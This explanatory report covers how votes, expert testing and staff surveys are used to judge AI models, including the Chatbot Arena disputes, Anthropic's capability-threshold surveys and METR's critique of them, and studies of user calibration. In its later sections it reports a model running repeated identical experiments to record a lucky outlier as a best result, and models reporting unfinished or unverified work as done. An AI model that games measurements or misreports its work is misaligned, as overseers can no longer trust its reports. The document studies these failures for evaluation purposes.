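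The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates strength from pairwise contests, on a scale like that of chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Suppose model A gets 640 of 1,000 votes against model B. A's estimated lead is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. If B also leads model C by 100 points, A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would win 76 percent of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

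Real votes are rarely that consistent, so a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses the same penalty as pretraining, −log p, where p is the probability of the actual vote given those scores. The resulting scores measure which answers visitors prefer, so correctness affects them only as far as visitors notice it and care about it.

### Length, formatting and tone

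In 2024, Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to Arena's rating formula, so that it could attribute part of a win to these features instead of to the model (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). They measured length differences relative to the total length of both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a difference of 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 against 500 counts as only 0.02.

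In the new ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, which agrees with the experiments on explanation length described earlier.

But the correction can go too far. A model that writes out its reasoning may give answers that are both longer and more often right, and the formula could then count some of the improvement in accuracy as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomized trials. Style can also be valuable in itself. A textbook published by Manning argues that training that makes a model more fun to use gives users something of value.

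In a follow-up, Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, the same win rate as a 100-point lead in the ratings. This doesn't show that tone caused the wins, since they may also have been better answers. A wish to be flattered doesn't fully explain the votes, since very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Still, a developer who trains a model to win such votes has an incentive to make it enthusiastic.

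### Which Llama 4 did people vote for?

In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, as quoted on the blog thezvi. The score put it in second place, but the version people could download was different. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version fell to fifth place when Arena controlled for style. The downloadable version entered the ranking at 32nd.

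The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). However, Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions (heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Meta denied training on test sets and attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to early technical problems at the services running the model. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). But he also said he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama.

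The fall to 32nd place makes the standard version look worse than it was, because many models in the ranking had nearly equal scores. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the standard version 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. The clearest problem was that the public received a different model from the one voters had judged.

### Private testing

The second dispute began the same month. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests and found that a few companies were privately testing many versions of their models and could choose which to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. Each score contains some random error, so the best of several scores tends to be too high, even if the versions are equally good. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere,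 which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test in which more than one version of the same model was submitted to Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, and a 17-point lead corresponds to winning only 52 percent of the votes. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the score by about 50 points.

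Arena replied that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappeared as new votes came in. It also said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argued that a simulated gain of 100 points depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

A rough calculation suggests that the two sides were measuring different things. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical copies would on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points, close to Arena's figure. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the variation would have to come from real differences in how much voters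 like them. New votes remove only the part of the gain that is due to luck.

Arena considers the second gain a benefit, arguing that testing helps companies find their best model. Testing does this if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. But a company that uses votes to choose among 27 versions may choose the most flattering one, and later voters will favor it too.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies could improve their results by training on data from the site. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges this test, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted.

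Both sides have a financial interest, since Arena now sells evaluations to companies that build models. Arena's rules as of April 2026, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions of a model privately, and only the developer receives the results. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score. Arena does now mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A company that offers a model on the site before release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

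### Testers, trial users and voters

The three groups of judges differ in ways that affect what they can notice.

| | OpenAI's expert testers | Users in the A/B test | Arena voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Experienced designers of model behaviour | A small sample of ChatGPT users | Anyone who visits the site |
| How long they judge | A lot of time with each new model | Ordinary use, including return visits | One pair of answers per vote |
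| Tasks | Conversations chosen to probe the model | Whatever they need done | Whatever they type |
| Standard | OpenAI's written principles and their own taste | Whether they like the reply | Which answer they prefer |

Trial users and voters don't have to know the right answer, and people often ask a question because they don't know it. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Voters who know their subject, such as programmers who run the code before voting, can judge answers better.

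The expert testers' advantage would not extend to every kind of fault. Excessive praise is visible in the conversation, and someone who has tested earlier versions can tell that it has increased. But a tester cannot use familiarity with a chatbot's tone to determine whether a cited court case exists. Hands-on testing is therefore most useful for noticing unexpected changes in manner and for suggesting what a formal test should measure.

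### Launches after the update

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence of them is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

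User approval has remained important. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company with that goal will find it hard to hold back a version that users like.

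Little is public about how informal testing affected launches in 2026. The best-documented example concerns a harmless quirk. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company traced this to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Training spread the habit to replies outside that personality.

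OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that employees immediately noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool. OpenAI had started training the model before it found the cause. As with the GPT-4o update, a reward signal changed the model's manner, and people noticed by talking to the model. But the company already knew about the goblins, so this was an easier test of its staff's perception. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often in public use than GPT-5.4 had.

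Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. In May 2026, it started correcting for two biases it had found in votes from ordinary chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a ranking of agents introduced in June also uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to repeat a request. In October, the site added an index of failures that includes unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task, both of which a voter could easily miss if they saw only a cheerful final message.

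## Staff impressions as evidence in safety decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for the most serious risks, requires the company to decide whether a powerful new model could automate AI research and would therefore need stronger safeguards. Fixed tests gave a clear answer as long as models failed them, but once models passed, Anthropic came to rely on the opinions of employees who worked with the models.

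### Why the tests stopped helping

A company could use a model that does AI research by itself to build a better model, which would do the research even faster. Anthropic worries that progress could become too fast for its current ways of assessing and reducing risk. It also treats skill at AI research as an early sign that a model could do research in other fields, including dangerous ones.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model that crossed this threshold would need strong security against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic would also have to argue in writing that it had identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

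Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored so high on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer show it fell short. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic judged that making it 300 times faster was equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), more than twice its result with the standard scaffold. Someone who had used only the standard one could easily have underestimated the model.

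Failing a test can show that a model isn't ready for a researcher's job, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is, because researchers also spend weeks on loosely defined problems and weigh competing priorities. Such work is hard to score automatically, so Anthropic asked its staff whether they thought the model could do it.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The survey asked 16 members of the technical staff whether three months of improvements to tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It therefore reported that none of the 16 believed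 Opus 4.6 could be made into such a replacement.

Anthropic had reasons to ask again. Several of the five had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as calling the model a likely replacement but doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with help. Staff also described weaknesses that matter in research, saying that the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, had trouble revising its plans when it got new information, and lost track of large codebases. But several respondents thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some guidance it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day.

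It was also hard to choose whom to ask without skewing the survey's result. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, who know a model best but may do work that is unusually easy to automate. This time, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Their work was more typical, but some of them may have seen less of what the model could do.

Sixteen people are a small sample, even for measuring opinion within one company. Five out of 16 is 31 percent, but if the 16 had been a random sample, the share among all technical staff could plausibly have been between 11 and 59 percent. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not show whether the staff were right, because people who use the same model with the same tools can easily make the same mistake.

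Anthropic did not treat the survey as conclusive. It called the case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", placed the model in a "gray zone", and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, in line with what its policy requires for models above the threshold. A wrong survey result would have done less harm than if Anthropic had relied on the survey to skip the report.

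### What METR objected to

Anthropic also relied on the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all its models together. METR, which had run the developer trials, reviewed the part about automated research. The most basic objection to the questionnaire in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that the lowest answer to the most important question was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked it straight away, the risk could still have been one that nobody would call very low.

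Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR found it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do. It rated the framing as a minor issue and the coarse answer options as a significant one.

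METR was also concerned that Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. This can bias the results even if nobody pressures the people contacted. Suppose 5 of 20 employees believe a model could replace a researcher, 15 believe it couldn't, and a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Seven people then say yes, three of them by mistake. Contacting those seven corrects the three mistakes and lowers the count to four, but misses the believer who said no by mistake. Contacting everyone would give the correct count of five.

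METR read summaries of the five conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, so it rated this as minor too. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that reply as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different." METR said an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

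METR published two versions of its review on May 8, 2026. The original covers the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to clarify that one respondent never directly answered and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. Neither correction affects the lowest answer or the framing. Anthropic had the right to veto the review during this pilot, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

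In its review, METR also questioned the reasoning around the survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate progress without replacing researchers entirely, for instance if it did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A survey about replacement would miss that danger even if its results were accurate.

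METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. But it found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic had also privately shared information such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

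### Too fast, but not replaceable

The same survey asked staff how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent. The median respondent therefore reported getting twice as much done.

In its review, METR doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, partly because developers in its first developer trial had misjudged their own speed. It was especially sceptical that people could judge a model's best performance after spending little time with it.

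Staff may therefore have overstated their own speedup while the survey understated the chance that the model could replace a colleague. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different questions. Overstating the speedup encourages caution, because it makes a model look closer to the threshold. But Anthropic based its decision mainly on the replacement question, where understating the chance makes the model look safer. Nobody has measured the size of either error, and people who overrate the help they get might also overrate the model's chance of replacing someone.

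Anthropic was surprised that some staff who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher reported very little speedup in their own work. It concluded that this was a misreading, which may be right, but a senior engineer could also reasonably believe that a model can do a junior colleague's job and still find it of little use in their own work.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

The dispute about speed intensified two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, reported that technical staff estimated their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. This was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average. For example, the ordinary mean of 2, 4 and 16 is about 7.3, and the geometric mean is about 5.

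Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. But it argued that faster staff don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

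Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what would follow if the claim in its title were literally true. The post defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave the company indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. If Redwood Research believed the claim, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and to match human AI researchers in about 2.5 years instead of five.

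The post's rough model attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. Algorithms improve L^0.55 × C^0.45 times as fast when staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computing power for experiments. If staff work four times as fast with no extra computing power, algorithms improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast, and overall progress is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a danger sign.

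Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies its formula to three values of L.

| How much faster staff work | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |

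If the fourfold gain is real and the exponent is 0.7, Mythos Preview had already doubled the pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take about a 40-fold gain, which fits this formula only if the exponent is about 0.25. However, Redwood Research trusts the formula only for gains below about 30-fold. It asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

The first row of the table is Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess at the true gain. Redwood also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Its guess isn't a measurement either, so the dispute is partly between two sets of impressions. The strongest part of the post is its complaint that the system card omitted the survey question and how long people spent answering it. A fourfold gain on last week's tasks, for example, would be worth much less than a fourfold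 gain in everything the staff do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave some of these details for a poll with almost the same result, which was probably the same poll. In March 2026, 130 employees from its research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. This wording excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. Counting that work can greatly inflate such estimates. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic cited METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate the benefit of AI. Anthropic still found it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster.

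In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees reported a gain of 50 percent. Later surveys found a median gain of 100 percent for Opus 4.6, and then four times the output for Mythos Preview. Because the surveys covered different groups of people, these increases don't measure how quickly the benefit grew, though they are consistent with rapid improvement.

### Daily work as the main evidence

By April 2026, Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. The second condition covers acceleration without full automation. Replacing entry-level researchers is no longer enough by itself.

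Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level employee. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffolding. In February, the numbers from a similar survey had fallen after Anthropic talked to the respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with these numbers, but it did not follow up this time. The initial answers were about as favourable as those for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic described the new model as a striking leap. Either the question measured progress poorly or the samples were too small to show it.

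The decision rested mainly on Anthropic's extensive use of Mythos Preview in its daily work, where the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, based this judgement on contact with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to explain to others, and it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

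Anthropic described some of the model's failures. In one, an employee asked whether the company's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model answered yes, then no, each time with a confident explanation. The employee then told it to run a test, which showed that the answer was yes. In another, the model was trying to make a program faster and ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result.

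Staff impressions had also been too favourable at first. In the early weeks, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, for example, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. But as with the survey, Anthropic followed up only on the claims that made the model look powerful, which it acknowledged could bias the picture. It did not check for contributions that staff had overlooked.

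Even the numerical evidence depended partly on employees' accounts. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, based on an index by Epoch AI, and tracks how fast it rises. With Mythos Preview, the score rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic concluded that human research had caused the speedup, largely because the people involved said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly. It also argued that any acceleration before Mythos Preview came from earlier models and was therefore no evidence about the new one. Redwood Research considered this reasoning backward, since a better model should accelerate research more than a weaker one did.

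Most staff impressions of models now come from working with agents rather than from chat. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's staff mainly copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their own programs. Now they use agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, and by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Employees can see whether a program runs or a service fails, which is far better evidence than a fluent answer. But agents also report on their own work, and people who believe a false report will overrate the agent that wrote it.

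Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports failures from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. While monitoring a software release, it checked for only one kind of error and reported no sign of errors, even as 77,000 of another kind piled up. These counts are more informative than a few anecdotes. But Claude itself picked out the failures, and without a similar count for human researchers, we can't tell from them how far the model was from replacing one.

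The card has no new survey about replacement. Anthropic again relied most on daily use, along with the pace of progress. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the capability index and Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with widely overlapping margins of error. Both models were about equally far above the older trend, which Anthropic took as evidence that the acceleration wasn't self-reinforcing. The company also used internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, including productivity estimates, but did not publish the ones used in this decision.

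METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because that would have required more hard tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model make poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritize. METR said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be more confident.

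Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report took the same position. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body connected with the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave the same two grounds as for Mythos 5: the model was not close to replacing research staff, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's tests were again consistent with this.

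METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The pilot assessed the risk of agents acting against their developers' intentions, not whether a model can automate research.

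## Practices that correct mistaken beliefs

In an ordinary chat, people can judge a chatbot only by its replies. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested whether people judge a chatbot better when they can also see a display of its internal activity. The display is meant to correct mistakes about a chatbot's manner, such as not noticing that it has begun to flatter, rather than mistakes about which tasks it can do.

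### A display of internal activity

The 246 American participants read the system prompt of a chatbot running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. They rated how empathetic, toxic, romantic, sycophantic, sophisticated and robotic they expected it to be, on scales from −10 to 10. Then they chatted with it for ten minutes about anything they liked and rated it again. The researchers divided the ratings by ten and compared them with scores computed from the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text.

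In the first session, nobody had the display, and ten minutes of conversation made people's ratings slightly less accurate. Their average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for a chatbot set up as a helpful assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for one that would play any character.

In the second session, one group again saw no display, another saw a chart of the scores based on the system prompt alone, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. People who saw either chart estimated the scores more accurately than people who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). Those who saw the changing chart were more accurate than those who saw the fixed one by a similar margin (d = 0.32, p = 0.037). Over the two sessions, people who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while the others did not.

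How much this means depends on the reference scores. To find a direction for empathy, v, the researchers had the model answer the same questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be the opposite. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. If a is the activation at the end of the user's latest message, the raw score is (a · v) / ‖v‖², or how far a extends along v, measured in lengths of v. They then rescaled the scores using the extremes from simulated conversations.

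Another model wrote system prompts with intended levels of each trait, and the scores closely followed those levels (R² of at least 0.90). Three people also checked a sample of the prompts. Neither check shows that the scores match the replies in an ordinary conversation. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy, although its score was negative on every turn. The researchers treat the rating as a large error, but they also write that the replies read as supportive, so the participant may have described them correctly.

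People with a chart also saw the same kind of scores the researchers used to grade them. Karny and colleagues answer that participants had to judge a whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy a number. That is fair, but remembering roughly what the chart had shown would still help. The scale is another problem. If all six scores were within 0.5 of zero, someone who never chatted and answered zero every time would have a smaller error than the average participant.

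If judges rated the transcripts without seeing the scores, their ratings could show whether the display helps people predict the chatbot's behavior or only what the display will show. The researchers also tested just one small model and did not preregister their hypotheses. To offer such a display, a company would need access to the model's activations, which outside developers building on a closed model don't normally have.

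### Wording that admits doubt

Hedged wording is meant to reduce overconfidence in single answers. Matching explanations to a model's confidence looked promising in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, and *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges directly on people. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of those three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

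| Group | Correct overall | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

First-person hedges made people more accurate, mainly by leading them to reject more wrong answers, but also made them less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges improved accuracy less, and that gain could be due to chance.

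The group without AI did best, but only because this AI was wrong half the time. Based on the rates in the table, people would do better with an assistant than without one if it were right more than about 75 percent of the time without hedges, or about 58 percent with first-person hedges. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way, which they may not.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the answer was right. This lowered people's accuracy when the AI was right: those in the impersonal group answered correctly 94.8 percent of the time without a hedge and 83.1 percent with one. Hedges should help more and do less harm if they appear mostly on doubtful answers.

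The phrase that introduces an answer also affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance rates for many phrases, including 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 percent for "I'm pretty certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be only seven judgements. Still, developers can't assume that users will interpret a phrase as intended.

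Stating confidence as a number avoids that ambiguity. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids for people making high-stakes decisions with AI advice. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's accuracy, while written explanations made little difference. Either remedy requires the model's confidence to be lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that training a model to be helpful and safe tends to make its confidence less accurate, and they want every benchmark to report calibration alongside accuracy.

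### Warnings and lists of abilities

A model can misdescribe its own abilities, but the software around it records which tools are connected and whether any ran. A product could therefore show "no web access" beside the chat, or mark each reply with the pages the model opened. Either label would target fabricated compliance. This remedy is inferred from the WildChat logs, which contain no test of it, and Kim and colleagues point out that users may overlook information placed to the side.

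*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested general warnings. Notices about risk lowered people's trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and notices about health risks in particular lowered it further. But the notices did not make people surer about when to rely on AI. Participants who did well on a test of AI literacy felt more confident in their decisions after a notice, while those who did badly mostly lost trust. The study measured how confident people felt, so it can't show whether anyone made better choices.

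A warning can also lower trust without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source reduced general trust, but AI-generated misinformation influenced people's reasoning as much as before.

### Interfaces that look less like a person

In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) attribute much of the confusion to the chat window, which borrows turn-taking and blinking dots from messaging apps. They propose interfaces that draw attention to the data, labour and energy behind a model. For instance, the animation shown before a reply could explain how the model works instead of suggesting that it is thinking. They also discuss a music generator built into a boombox, which people are likely to treat as an object rather than a companion.

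These are design proposals, and So and colleagues did not test whether they improve anyone's beliefs. They accept that such interfaces would be less convenient. The benefit may also be modest, since in the experiments on human-like cues, warmth had only a small effect on how competent a chatbot seemed.

More evidence supports smaller departures from plain chat. Research cited by So and colleagues found that showing several responses to the same request reduced overreliance, probably because users could see that the answers disagreed. Kim and colleagues cite experiments that highlighted the uncertain parts of code suggestions and search answers, with encouraging results. Both designs give users information about the particular answer they are reading.

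### How a team can replace impressions with a test

Suppose a company wants an assistant to draft replies to customers' emails, and a few trial conversations have impressed a manager. The team should first collect real emails, perhaps 200 drawn at random from the past three months, including the dull and badly written ones, because the emails that staff remember are unlikely to be typical. If a rare type is important, such as reports of injuries, the team can add extra examples and give their results separately. Even if all 200 replies were faultless, the true error rate could still be about 1.5 percent.

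Before anyone runs the model, everyone involved in the decision should write down what percentage of replies they expect to be acceptable for each type of email. A number is better than "Unlikely", the answer option METR criticized in Anthropic's survey. Without a written prediction, people easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result.

In this example, the manager predicts 90 percent for every type.

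| Type of email | Emails | Predicted acceptable | Actually acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | 100 | 90% | 94% |
| Refunds | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Several questions at once | 40 | 90% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 90% | 86% |

The manager's estimate was only 4 points too high overall, but 30 points too high for emails with several questions. The company could let the assistant draft replies to the first two types of email and have staff answer the third.

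The team should also decide in advance how to score the replies. It might decide that an acceptable reply gets the facts right, answers every question and promises nothing the company can't deliver. It should set the pass mark then too, because a team that has spent months on a product will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

Each email should then go to the assistant several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Suppose the assistant always handles 160 of the 200 emails correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is 90 percent, but over three runs it will get only about 165 emails (160 + 40 × 0.5³), or 82.5 percent, right every time.

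Graders shouldn't know whether the assistant or an employee wrote each reply. The team can remove names and telltale formatting, then shuffle the two sets of replies together. This keeps a grader's opinion of AI out of the scores, though it won't stop graders from preferring longer answers. If two people grade some of the same replies, the team can see how much the result depends on the grader.

The team should repeat the test whenever the model, system prompt or tools change. Suppose the old version got 170 emails right and the new one gets 176. The new version may have fixed 14 failures and introduced eight new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. Someone should still read the eight new failures before the team switches versions.

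The main drawback is the labour. Grading three replies to each of 200 emails takes 20 hours at two minutes a reply, so teams often have another model do the grading.

### Why people still have to read the outputs

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for teams that automate their grading. A language model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a grading model, while the user marks some outputs good or bad. The tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks, measured by the share of bad outputs they catch and the share of good ones they wrongly reject. For example, if 20 of 100 outputs are bad, and the checks reject 15 of those and eight of the 80 good ones, they catch 75 percent of the bad outputs and wrongly reject 10 percent of the good ones.

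Nine practitioners tried the tool on a prompt that extracted names from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some added criteria after seeing failures they hadn't imagined. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. For example, two participants first wanted every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

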